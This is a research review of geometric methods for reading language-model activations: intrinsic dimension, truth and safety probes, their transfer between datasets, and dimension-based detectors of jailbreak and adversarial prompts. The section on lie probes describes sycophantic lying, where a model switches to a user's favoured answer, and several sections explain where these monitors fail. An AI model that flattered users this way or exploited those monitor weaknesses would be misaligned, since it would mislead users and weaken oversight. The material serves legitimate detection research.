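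LID also changed when Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to follow instructions. Over 3,000 training steps, the model's accuracy and average LID both rose, even though a high LID is supposed to indicate a false answer. An alarm threshold chosen before fine-tuning would probably flag too many answers afterward.

### A test in which LID failed

Cho and colleagues tested LID on nine of their 11 models and found an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58. Comparing an activation's distances to the mean activations of true and false answers gave 0.78 to 0.94 on the same data. Their experiment differed from Yin and colleagues' in several ways:

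| | Yin and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | The model | The dataset |
| Questions | Four general datasets | TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions |
| Answers per question | One | A true one and a false one |
| Number of neighbors | 500 | 20 |
| Density correction | Yes | No |
| Meaning of a high LID | False, by hypothesis | Whichever meaning gave the higher AUROC |
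| AUROC of LID | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The source of the answers matters most. Under the mixing hypothesis, a false answer has a high LID because the model made it up. The false answers in TruthfulQA are misconceptions that people often repeat, so they resemble natural human text. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect a high LID for them.

Pairing the answers also controls for question difficulty. Each question contributes both a true and a false answer, so a score that depends only on question difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5. We would expect this result if much of the signal in the earlier experiment came from the questions.

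TruthfulQA is also difficult for methods based on uncertainty, because models often assert misconceptions confidently. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on the four models for which Cho and colleagues report it. The probability Qwen2-7B gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA, but 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets. If LID mainly reflects uncertainty, it should fail on TruthfulQA too.

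Using 20 neighbors instead of 500 adds a lot of noise, because it raises the standard error to about 24% of the dimension. Yin and colleagues report average LIDs of 9.4 for true answers and 12.4 for false ones on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the extra noise would lower the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.70 on TriviaQA and to 0.64 on CoQA. The small neighborhood can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

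The second experiment tests a different claim from the first and so does not refute it. It is evidence against the idea that false statements have a higher LID regardless of who wrote them, but it does not show whether LID can detect a model's own errors. Settling that would require running both methods on the same generated answers, with the same number of neighbors.

Such a test might also reduce the advantage of class means. Cho and colleagues' class-mean detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers to multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, but only 0.688 on answers the model chose itself. They also had Qwen2-7B write free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but reported no AUROC because their two automatic judges disagreed too often about which answers were correct.

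Class means also have an advantage in this comparison because they use labels, while LID does not. Other scores computed without labels did about as badly as LID. On three models, the local outlier factor scored 0.52 to 0.57 and the length of the activation vector scored 0.51 to 0.62.

### How many dimensions carry the truth signal

Cho and colleagues measured a second kind of dimension, the number of directions that help distinguish true from false answers. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the label, and then fitted a probe using only the first few of these directions.

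In all 11 models, performance peaked with 2 to 8 directions. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 directions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions gave the probe more noise to fit. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell only from 0.951 with 2 directions to 0.939 with 32. The best number of directions depends on the data. In a separate test of Qwen2-7B, it was 2 for CommonsenseQA, 3 for SciQ, 5 for FEVER and 12 for TruthfulQA, although 8 did almost as well on TruthfulQA.

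The activations varied in more directions than this, with an intrinsic dimension of about 8 to 12 at the layers where probes worked best. Probes tended to work better where intrinsic dimension was lower, but it explained only 18% of the variation in their AUROC. Probe performance depended more on whether true and false answers differed along the directions that the probe used.

Position was more useful than density for detecting false answers, because true and false answers lay in different places but had similar local densities. In one comparison within an eight-dimensional subspace, a trained probe scored 0.773, distance to the class means 0.771, a vote among the ten nearest neighbors 0.748, and a comparison of the local densities of true and false answers 0.701.

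The probe's direction also affects what the model writes. Cho and colleagues added this direction to Qwen2-7B's activations at various strengths while the model answered 617 new questions. The error rate was 0.61 at one extreme of strength and 0.52 at the other, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. Results from a different method suggest that the signal's causal effect needs at most five dimensions. That method swapped parts of stored activations and checked whether a classifier's prediction changed, so it does not show how many dimensions the model itself uses.

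### Transfer between datasets

A probe that works on one dataset can fail on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The average AUROC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank true and false answers in reverse. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher, which shows that the activations contained the information but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction.

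Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one worked much better for some models. The AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, so either difference could explain their lower scores.

Restricting the probe to a few directions also improved its scores on datasets it wasn't trained on. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 coordinates scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.69 on FEVER. A probe restricted to five directions scored 0.64 and 0.79.

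LID seems to depend less on the dataset. When Yin and colleagues took an answer's neighbors from a different dataset, the AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.77, about the same as with neighbors from its own dataset. LID does not rely on a learned direction that could be wrong for a new dataset. However, all four datasets consist of questions with mostly short answers, so this is a milder test than the move from TruthfulQA to HaluEval.

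### Dimension and surprisal

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that dimension tracks a model's uncertainty. They treated the tokens of each prompt as a cloud of points, estimated the cloud's dimension at each layer with GRIDE, and compared it with the prompt's average *surprisal*. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it in advance, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6.

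Across 2,244 prompts, those with higher surprisal had a higher dimension in all four models tested, starting from the early layers. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7. This fits the finding that shuffling a prompt's tokens raises its dimension, since shuffled text is harder to predict.

Their explanation starts at the model's last layer, where a linear map turns the final activations into scores for every possible next token. The dimension of the scores therefore closely follows the dimension of the activations. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities, whose *entropy* measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the scores vary in more directions, the model has more ways to spread probability over different tokens, and entropy tends to be higher.

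A simple case shows the relationship. Suppose the model chooses its probabilities for K tokens at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. The average entropy is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ log K − 0.42.

This is 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100. Real models do not assign probabilities this way. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the average entropy was 0.6, so dimension explains only about a third of the variation. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between kinds of text, because the texts came from 22 kinds of source, such as scientific papers.

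### A malicious-prompt classifier

Viswanathan and colleagues next used dimension to detect malicious prompts before the model responds. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, estimated its dimension at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on these estimates. They tested the method on three datasets, each with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

They compared this classifier with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models trained to recognize unsafe text. They also trained a logistic regression on the entropy of next-token predictions, averaged over the prompt. They obtained these predictions with the *tuned lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The table gives the accuracy of each method. Guessing would score 0.50.

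| Method | Malicious collection | Jailbreak collection | Attack collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension at each layer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Entropy at each layer | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The large lead over the two safety models arose partly because both logistic regressions learned from thousands of labeled prompts in the same collection as the test prompts, while the safety models used their own general rules.

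Entropy did better than dimension on two of the three collections. On those two, dimension may mainly reflect how predictable the text is, which entropy measures more directly. But similar accuracy does not prove that the two measures carry the same information. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between dimension and tuned-lens entropy was about −0.5 near layer 20 and became positive only in late layers. Checking whether the two classifiers make mistakes on the same prompts would show how much dimension adds to entropy.

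On Jailbreak prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, grouped into narrow ranges of length, dimension was only 59–68% accurate, while entropy was 88–98% accurate. This reverses the result on longer Jailbreak prompts, where dimension appeared to add a great deal. The reason is unclear, but the long prompts in this collection may differ from the short ones in source or style.

Prompt length could affect the result, because dimension estimates change with the number of points. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this problem in their surprisal experiment by cutting every text to 1,024 tokens. In the classifier experiment, lengths varied by up to a factor of two, and the researchers do not report matching the lengths of malicious and benign prompts. Length is unlikely to explain all of the classifier's accuracy, which was still 79–97% on the Malicious collection and 88–97% on the Attack collection within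 narrow length ranges.

The Attack collection has a more serious problem: a classifier could score well on it by distinguishing documents from instructions, without detecting anything malicious. The benign examples come from the Pile, a large set of documents for training language models, while the malicious examples are prompts people wrote to manipulate a chatbot. A fairer test would use harmless chatbot instructions of similar length and style as its benign examples.

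Viswanathan and colleagues also report that the classifier transferred well between collections, especially when they trained it on Malicious or Attack. Quirks of a single collection are therefore a less likely explanation, but all three collections could still share a difference in style, such as the elaborate wording of many jailbreak prompts.

### CurvaLID

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, measure dimension outside the monitored model. They feed word vectors from an existing language model, such as RoBERTa, to a small convolutional network trained to recognize which of four benign datasets a prompt comes from. They then estimate a prompt's LID from its nearest neighbors in the network's second-to-last layer.

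They add a measure of how sharply the text changes direction from word to word. For neighboring words with vectors u and v, it equals the angle between them divided by 1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖, so longer vectors give a higher value. They average it over the prompt at each of the two convolutional layers. A second small network uses these two averages and the LID to classify the prompt as benign or adversarial.

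In a test on 1,200 benign and 1,319 adversarial prompts, CurvaLID detected every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the benign ones. The average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones, and classifying prompts by LID alone was 95% accurate.

CurvaLID never uses the activations of the model it protects, so these results are not evidence that a model's own local geometry reveals attacks. An adversarial prompt could have a high LID in the small network and an ordinary one in the protected model. CurvaLID could still be a useful filter.

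CurvaLID does not simply flag every unfamiliar dataset. The small network learns features that distinguish four benign datasets, and all the adversarial prompts come from other datasets, so a high LID might mean only that a prompt resembles none of the four. This could explain much of the success, but when Yung and colleagues trained on two of the benign datasets and tested on the other two, accuracy was still 98.2%.

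Style remains a plausible explanation. The benign prompts are mostly clear questions and instructions, while the adversarial ones include long role-playing instructions, altered math problems, and harmful requests followed by a machine-generated string of characters. Yung and colleagues generated a universal string for these requests, so all 349 probably have the same ending. A detector could learn to recognize that ending rather than the harmful content.

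The test of CurvaLID in nine other languages has a similar flaw. The harmful prompts were in languages such as Chinese, Thai and Swahili, but the benign ones came from the same English datasets as before. A detector that flagged everything not in English would have scored perfectly, so the reported accuracy of 99.4% does not show that CurvaLID recognizes harmful requests in other languages.

The check on length is also limited. Yung and colleagues removed the half of the benign prompts that had fewer than 106 characters, and accuracy barely changed, at 99.0%. But many of the remaining benign prompts could be much shorter than the adversarial ones. The method also pads every prompt to the same size, so the small network can detect length directly from the padding.

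Their own results show how strongly length can affect dimension. When they estimated a single dimension from all the word vectors in a prompt, the estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with prompt length and did not separate adversarial from benign prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues used a different estimator, different vectors and mostly longer prompts, so the correlation may be weaker in their data, but it is still a good reason to match prompt lengths in any test of this kind.

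### The missing baseline

Neither study compared its prompt detector with a plain probe on the monitored model's activations. Viswanathan and colleagues used two safety models and entropy as baselines. Yung and colleagues compared CurvaLID with seven other defenses, but used published scores for those defenses instead of rerunning them on their own prompts.

A plain probe may detect jailbreaks as well as a dimension-based classifier. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) decomposed the activations of several language models into a small number of patterns, without estimating dimension, and found that jailbreak and benign prompts formed clearly separate clusters. Differences in style could also have produced these clusters, but a probe and a dimension-based classifier trained and tested on the same prompts would have the same opportunity to use those differences.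 If the probe did equally well, estimating dimension would add computation without improving detection.

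## Predicting whether a probe will transfer to new data

Probes for harmful inputs can fail on new datasets, as the truth probes trained on TruthfulQA did. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) detected malicious inputs with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), even an ordinary typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, which breaks probes that read only that position. The activations settle within a few tokens, so a probe that reads slightly later still works.

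One way to study these failures is to measure the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of linear probes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to detect whether a language model had answered correctly. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but probes for biology and arithmetic mostly failed on other datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the researchers concluded that truthfulness has a different direction in each task. However, cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in transfer performance (R² from a linear fit).

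### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The ordinary cosine gives every direction in activation space equal importance. *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* instead weights directions by how much the new data vary along them. For probes with weight vectors u and v, and new data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

similarity = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

The similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, because the numerator is the covariance of those scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

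Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between the two. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) give nearly the same scores on this data, even though they point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92. For example, an activation one standard deviation above the mean in both directions raises the first probe's score by 10.5 and the second's by 9.5. The probes' Mahalanobis cosine similarity is 0.995.

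Anisotropy makes this situation common because it leaves most directions with little variance. A probe's weights along those directions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the ordinary cosine, so two probes that differ greatly there can have a low cosine and still agree on almost every input.

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along each direction. This similarity multiplies by it instead, because when a coordinate shrinks, its weight must grow to keep the score the same.

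### Tests on truthfulness and other concepts

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the measure to ten truthfulness datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama-3.3-70B. Five datasets covered different kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Three came from existing tests of deception. The other two covered unusual kinds of lying:

- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.
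- For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against the user's expectation, so they counted it as the lie.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying. The expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to rank them in reverse. This makes sense because its training labels marked true statements as lies.

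Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted these successes and failures with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Each observation was a pair of datasets, one for training the probe and one for testing it. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* extended the test to other models, layers and concepts:

| Model and task | Mahalanobis R² | Ordinary R² |
|---|---|---|
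| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of an author or person | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Three other layers of the 70-billion-parameter model gave values between 0.96 and 0.99. The ordinary cosine's R² for that model on truthfulness was 0.44 here and 0.56 in the original study, both far below the Mahalanobis value.

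The measure has to use the full covariance matrix because the directions in which activations vary most are combinations of many coordinates. A simpler version that weights each coordinate by its own variance had an R² of only 0.002 on the general language tasks.

Two datasets may share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. But its training data included every kind of lie in the test, so this result does not show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on every task did nearly as well as task-specific ones, but probes trained without the target task did substantially worse.

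Transfer can also change when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Researchers still use the ordinary cosine. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three tasks in five models. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. The paper interprets this as evidence that the tasks use nearly independent subspaces. But without covariance weighting, low cosines cannot show whether the directions give unrelated scores. A cosine of 0.1 also may not be negligible, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016.

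### Why the similarity tracks AUROC

Let δ be the difference between the two class means in the new data, and W the average covariance within each class. For a probe with weights w, the *signal-to-noise ratio* is

s = w·δ / √(wᵀWw).

This is the class separation along the probe's direction. Suppose each class's scores follow a normal distribution. If we draw one positive and one negative case at random, the difference between their scores has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀWw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

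AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The derivation compares w with a reference probe r = W⁻¹δ, known as the Fisher discriminant, which has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any linear probe on the new data. That highest ratio is the *Fisher distance*, z = √(δᵀW⁻¹δ). If the classes are equally common, the covariance of all the data is

Σ = W + ¼δδᵀ,

because the spread between the class means adds to the spread within classes. Writing v for wᵀWw, we have w·δ = s√v, and the three terms in the similarity formula become

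wᵀΣr = s√v · (1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣw = v · (1 + s²/4)

rᵀΣr = z² · (1 + z²/4).

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

similarity = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

For a given dataset, z is fixed, so both the similarity and AUROC depend only on s. The table shows their values when z is 20. The last column gives values of the line 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity, which has the same slope as the curve at the curve's center.

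| s | Similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

AUROC and similarity level off at roughly the same rate as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship stops being linear near the top because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

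When z is large, the similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the probe's scores and the true labels, coded as 0 and 1. This happens because a reference probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores nearly equivalent to the labels, so agreeing with the reference is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels.

### When the relation breaks down

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* identifies four conditions that break the straight-line relation.

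The similarity equals s/z when it is computed with the within-class covariance W instead of the full covariance Σ. It then no longer levels off as AUROC does, and R² on the main truthfulness data falls from 0.98 to 0.83.

The relation is also weaker when the reference probe is far from the Fisher discriminant. R² was 0.79 when the reference was the difference between the class means. Logistic regression worked as a reference because its similarities to other probes closely matched those of the Fisher discriminant.

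If the Fisher distance is small, each dataset has its own line. The slope at the center is about 0.25 when z is 1, 0.40 when z is 2, and 0.56 when z is large. In simulated data with Fisher distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line fitted to all the datasets had an R² of 0.67.

Class imbalance also changes the slope, because the factor of ¼ in the formula becomes p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases. Across simulated datasets with 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.4% positive cases, the combined R² was 0.84. Real chatbot traffic may contain very few harmful prompts, so a developer would need to compute the similarity on a balanced sample.

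### Why this is not yet a forecast

The main limitation is that computing the similarity requires labeled examples from the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The similarity is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe did or did not transfer than for predicting whether one will.

The experiments may come even closer to directly testing the old probe on the new data than the formula suggests. The reference probe and the covariance were fitted on half of the new data, and the old probe's AUROC was measured on the other half. Every Fisher distance on the fitting half was above 20, which implies an AUROC of essentially 1. By comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen data corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 2.3. With thousands of coordinates and at most a few thousand examples, much of the apparent separation on the fitting half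 could be overfitting. The reference probe's scores on that half would then nearly reproduce the labels, and the similarity would mostly measure how well the old probe did on that half, which would be expected to predict its performance on the other half.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* suggests finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method as future work. If this worked, developers could estimate transfer without labeling the new data.

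High similarity also does not guarantee good accuracy. If every activation in the new data moves by the same amount, the similarity and AUROC don't change, but the old cut-off might flag every input or none.

The measure is also global. It uses one covariance matrix for a whole dataset and gives one value for each pair of probes, so it does not describe the neighborhood of any particular input.

### Stability on the training distribution

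A probe may be unreliable even without a distribution shift if a different training sample would have produced a very different probe. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) proposes a condition for avoiding this.

Huang considers probes that use only the k directions in which activations are largest. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix Γ, the average of hhᵀ over all activations h. Each direction's eigenvalue is the average squared size of the activations along it. If the *eigengap*, the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues, is small, sampling noise can swap or mix their directions.

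Let Δ be the error in estimating Γ from a sample, measured as the largest error in any direction. A standard theorem bounds the angle θ between the true and estimated k-dimensional subspaces:

sin θ ≤ Δ / eigengap.

For example, if the first three eigenvalues are 10, 6 and 1 and the probe uses two directions, the eigengap is 5. An estimation error of 1 then limits the rotation to about 12 degrees. If few inputs lie near the probe's boundary, a rotation this small changes few classifications. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples, so if the eigengap were half as large, the same guarantee would require about four times as many examples.

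To check a real network, Huang suggests the following steps:

1. Collect activations and limit extreme values if there are many outliers.
2. Estimate Γ and find the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues.
3. Split the data in half, estimate Γ on each half, and take half the difference between the two estimates as Δ.
4. Judge the probe stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap.

Simulations supported the theory. With sample sizes from 100 to 1,000, the rotation always stayed within the bound, and the error rate changed sharply at about 500 examples. Huang did not test the condition on a real network.

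The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a probe that fails the check may still be stable. Passing doesn't guarantee a small rotation either, since the bound allows 64 degrees when Δ is 90% of the eigengap. More fundamentally, Γ contains no labels, so the check gives the same result for a harmfulness probe and a text-length probe that use the same activations and the same k, even if the leading directions carry information only about length. Stability on one distribution also doesn't imply transfer to another. Two samples of short prompts can produce the same probe, and that probe can still fail on long prompts.

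### Which geometric readouts generalize

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared three ways of deciding whether a prompt is safe. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer of nine language models and scored it in each of these ways:

- The centroid readout compares its distances to the mean safe activation and the mean unsafe one.
- The neighbor readout compares its average cosine distances to the eight nearest safe activations and the eight nearest unsafe ones.
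- The linear readout uses an ordinary logistic-regression probe.

They summarized each set of scores across the layers, for example by the lowest score and the share of layers on the unsafe side, and trained a final classifier on the summaries. In the transfer tests, they trained on six of the seven safety benchmarks and tested on the seventh. They classed BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard before comparing methods. The table gives AUROC except in the last column, which shows the share of unsafe prompts detected when 5% of safe prompts are wrongly flagged.

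| Readout | Same benchmarks | All held-out | Hard held-out | Detected, hard held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 38% |
| Neighbor | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 34% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29% |

The centroid readout was the worst on familiar benchmarks but the best on the hard held-out ones. The neighbor readout, the only one that uses local geometry, had the largest drop between the two. Adding it to the centroid readout lowered AUROC on the hard held-out benchmarks from 0.837 to 0.773, probably because the nearest stored prompts resemble a new prompt in style or topic, which may be related to safety in one benchmark but not in another. The centroid readout uses class means, which average out many such details.

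Sim and Park also measured the separation between safe and unsafe scores in the later layers, before the final classifier. When they held out the hard benchmarks, the linear readout's separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the held-out data, while the centroid readout's fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Some of the linear readout's drop is probably ordinary overfitting, since its training separation was measured on the same prompts used to fit its weights.

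The advantage of class means is small and depends on the benchmark. Sim and Park tested a related method that scores activations along the line between the class means. It averaged 0.839 on the hard benchmarks, compared with 0.822 for a similar method that uses linear probes. The whole difference comes from ToxicChat (0.877 versus 0.799). The two methods were nearly tied on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the linear method was better on BeaverTails. Across all seven benchmarks, they tied at 0.889.

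### Local geometry and errors on single inputs

No published study appears to have tested whether local intrinsic dimension (LID) or neighborhood density predicts an activation probe's errors on single inputs. Some related evidence exists, mostly about whole classifiers.

The closest result for LID comes from *LIDL* (2022), which found that classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing pictures were less accurate on images with higher estimated LID. Visual complexity could explain the result, because a simple shape such as the digit 1 may both have a low LID and be easy to classify. A comparison within each class would help rule this out.

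The evidence for density is somewhat stronger. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum et al., 2020) found that improbable activations indicate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little relevant training data. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda et al., 2023) used distances to the nearest neighbors in a classifier's hidden layers to correct its confidence. The method divides the classifier's raw scores by a number that depends on these distances. For example, if one of two classes scores 2 higher than the other, its probability is 88%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 73% without changing the predicted class. The correction made confidence more accurate under distribution shift for many image classifiers.

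Distance alone doesn't measure whether the neighbors' labels agree. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) argues that ignoring these labels limits how much distance-based methods can improve uncertainty estimates.

Two methods apply similar ideas to probing. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) replaces a single probe with a probability distribution over possible probes. This separates epistemic uncertainty from *aleatory uncertainty*, which remains even with plenty of data because the labels are ambiguous. *DirectProbe* (2021) uses the distances between a test activation and clusters of training activations to find difficult examples. One was the word "our" in "our new mobile number". Its activation lay near those of words with a different label from the one annotators had chosen, and either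 label was defensible. The case study covered a few examples and did not measure how well distance predicts errors.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides further evidence at the level of whole datasets. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them, then trained new probes on each altered dataset. In every model family they tested, AUROC fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Because the probes were new, a direction fitted to the original statements cannot explain the decline. Predictability roughly measures how common similar text was in the model's training data, not the density of activations around an input.

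Density may be a weak guide to a linear probe's errors, because the probe's score depends on an activation's position along one direction, while density depends on its position in all directions. If an activation is far from every training example only in directions the probe ignores, the probe can still classify it correctly.

The probe's own confidence is a simpler indicator. Sim and Park found that the best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 on all prompts, but only 0.758 on the 30% for which it was least confident. Some of this drop occurs because removing the most confident predictions leaves a narrower range of scores to rank. Even so, a density or LID score would be useful only if it identified errors that low confidence misses.

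## Comparing dimension with class separation as a forecast

To compare geometric predictors, researchers need a tool that works well on some datasets and badly on others, such as steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Class separation predicts steering's success much better than intrinsic dimension does. Dimension is more informative in other settings, but a low value can be either a good or a bad sign.

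### Steering vectors and their uneven success

The usual way to build a steering vector starts from questions with two possible answers. One example in Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, is a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. To make a model more short-sighted, a researcher records its activation after the question and the impatient answer (x⁺), then after the same question and the patient answer (x⁻). The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

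μ = (1/n) Σ (x⁺ − x⁻).

The steering vector μ is the difference between the two class means. When the model answers a new question, the researcher replaces its activation h with h + λμ, where λ sets the steering strength.

The effect appears in the logits, the model's raw scores for the two answers. *Steerability* is the slope of a line fitted to the average logit difference (impatient minus patient) at several values of λ. If the average is −2 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1, the steerability is 2.5.

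Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about personality and attitudes. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for about a third of all test prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The method was always the same, so the difference must come from the behaviors or their activations. Researchers have the activations used to build a vector before they steer with it, so they can test whether the geometry of those activations predicts the result.

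### Four predictors on 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran this test on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. They computed four measures on half of each dataset and steerability on the other half:

- The signal-to-noise ratio is ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻), where Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the two classes. If μ has length 3 and the variances are 10 and 8, the ratio is 9/18 = 0.5. Unlike the ratio used for probe transfer, it counts variance in every direction.
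- Mean alignment is the average cosine between μ and the individual differences x⁺ − x⁻.
- Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary usually still separates the two classes after a random projection.
- Intrinsic dimension is the TwoNN estimate for the set of differences x⁺ − x⁻.

The table shows how each measure correlated with steerability. Each observation is one dataset at one layer. The last two columns combine all the models.

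| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Controlling for layer means subtracting each layer's average from both variables, which leaves only differences between datasets. The correlation for intrinsic dimension then nearly disappears. Dimension therefore weakly predicts which layer to steer at, but has almost no value for predicting which behaviors are steerable. The signal-to-noise ratio helps predict both.

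Dimension is probably a poor forecast because it ignores the size of the variation. Suppose every difference vector in a dataset has a component of 10 along one shared direction, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 50 other directions. The dimension is about 50, but the vectors are nearly parallel, with a mean alignment above 0.99. In a second dataset, each vector has a component of 1 along the shared direction and a component between −5 and 5 along one other direction. This dataset has a dimension of 1 and a mean alignment of 0.46, so a single steering vector suits the first dataset much better.

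The sign of the correlation also depended on the subject. The correlation was between −0.29 and −0.07 on the persona datasets, between 0.19 and 0.55 on truthfulness, and between 0.40 and 0.62 on safety. Some of these correlations are moderate even though the overall figure is low, but a forecaster facing a new kind of behavior would not know which sign to expect. The figures also do not control for layer. There are only five truthfulness datasets, so most of the observations in that group are the same datasets at different layers.

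TwoNN gave one value for each whole set of difference vectors, so this did not test local intrinsic dimension (LID). LID could still help identify the particular prompts on which steering fails.

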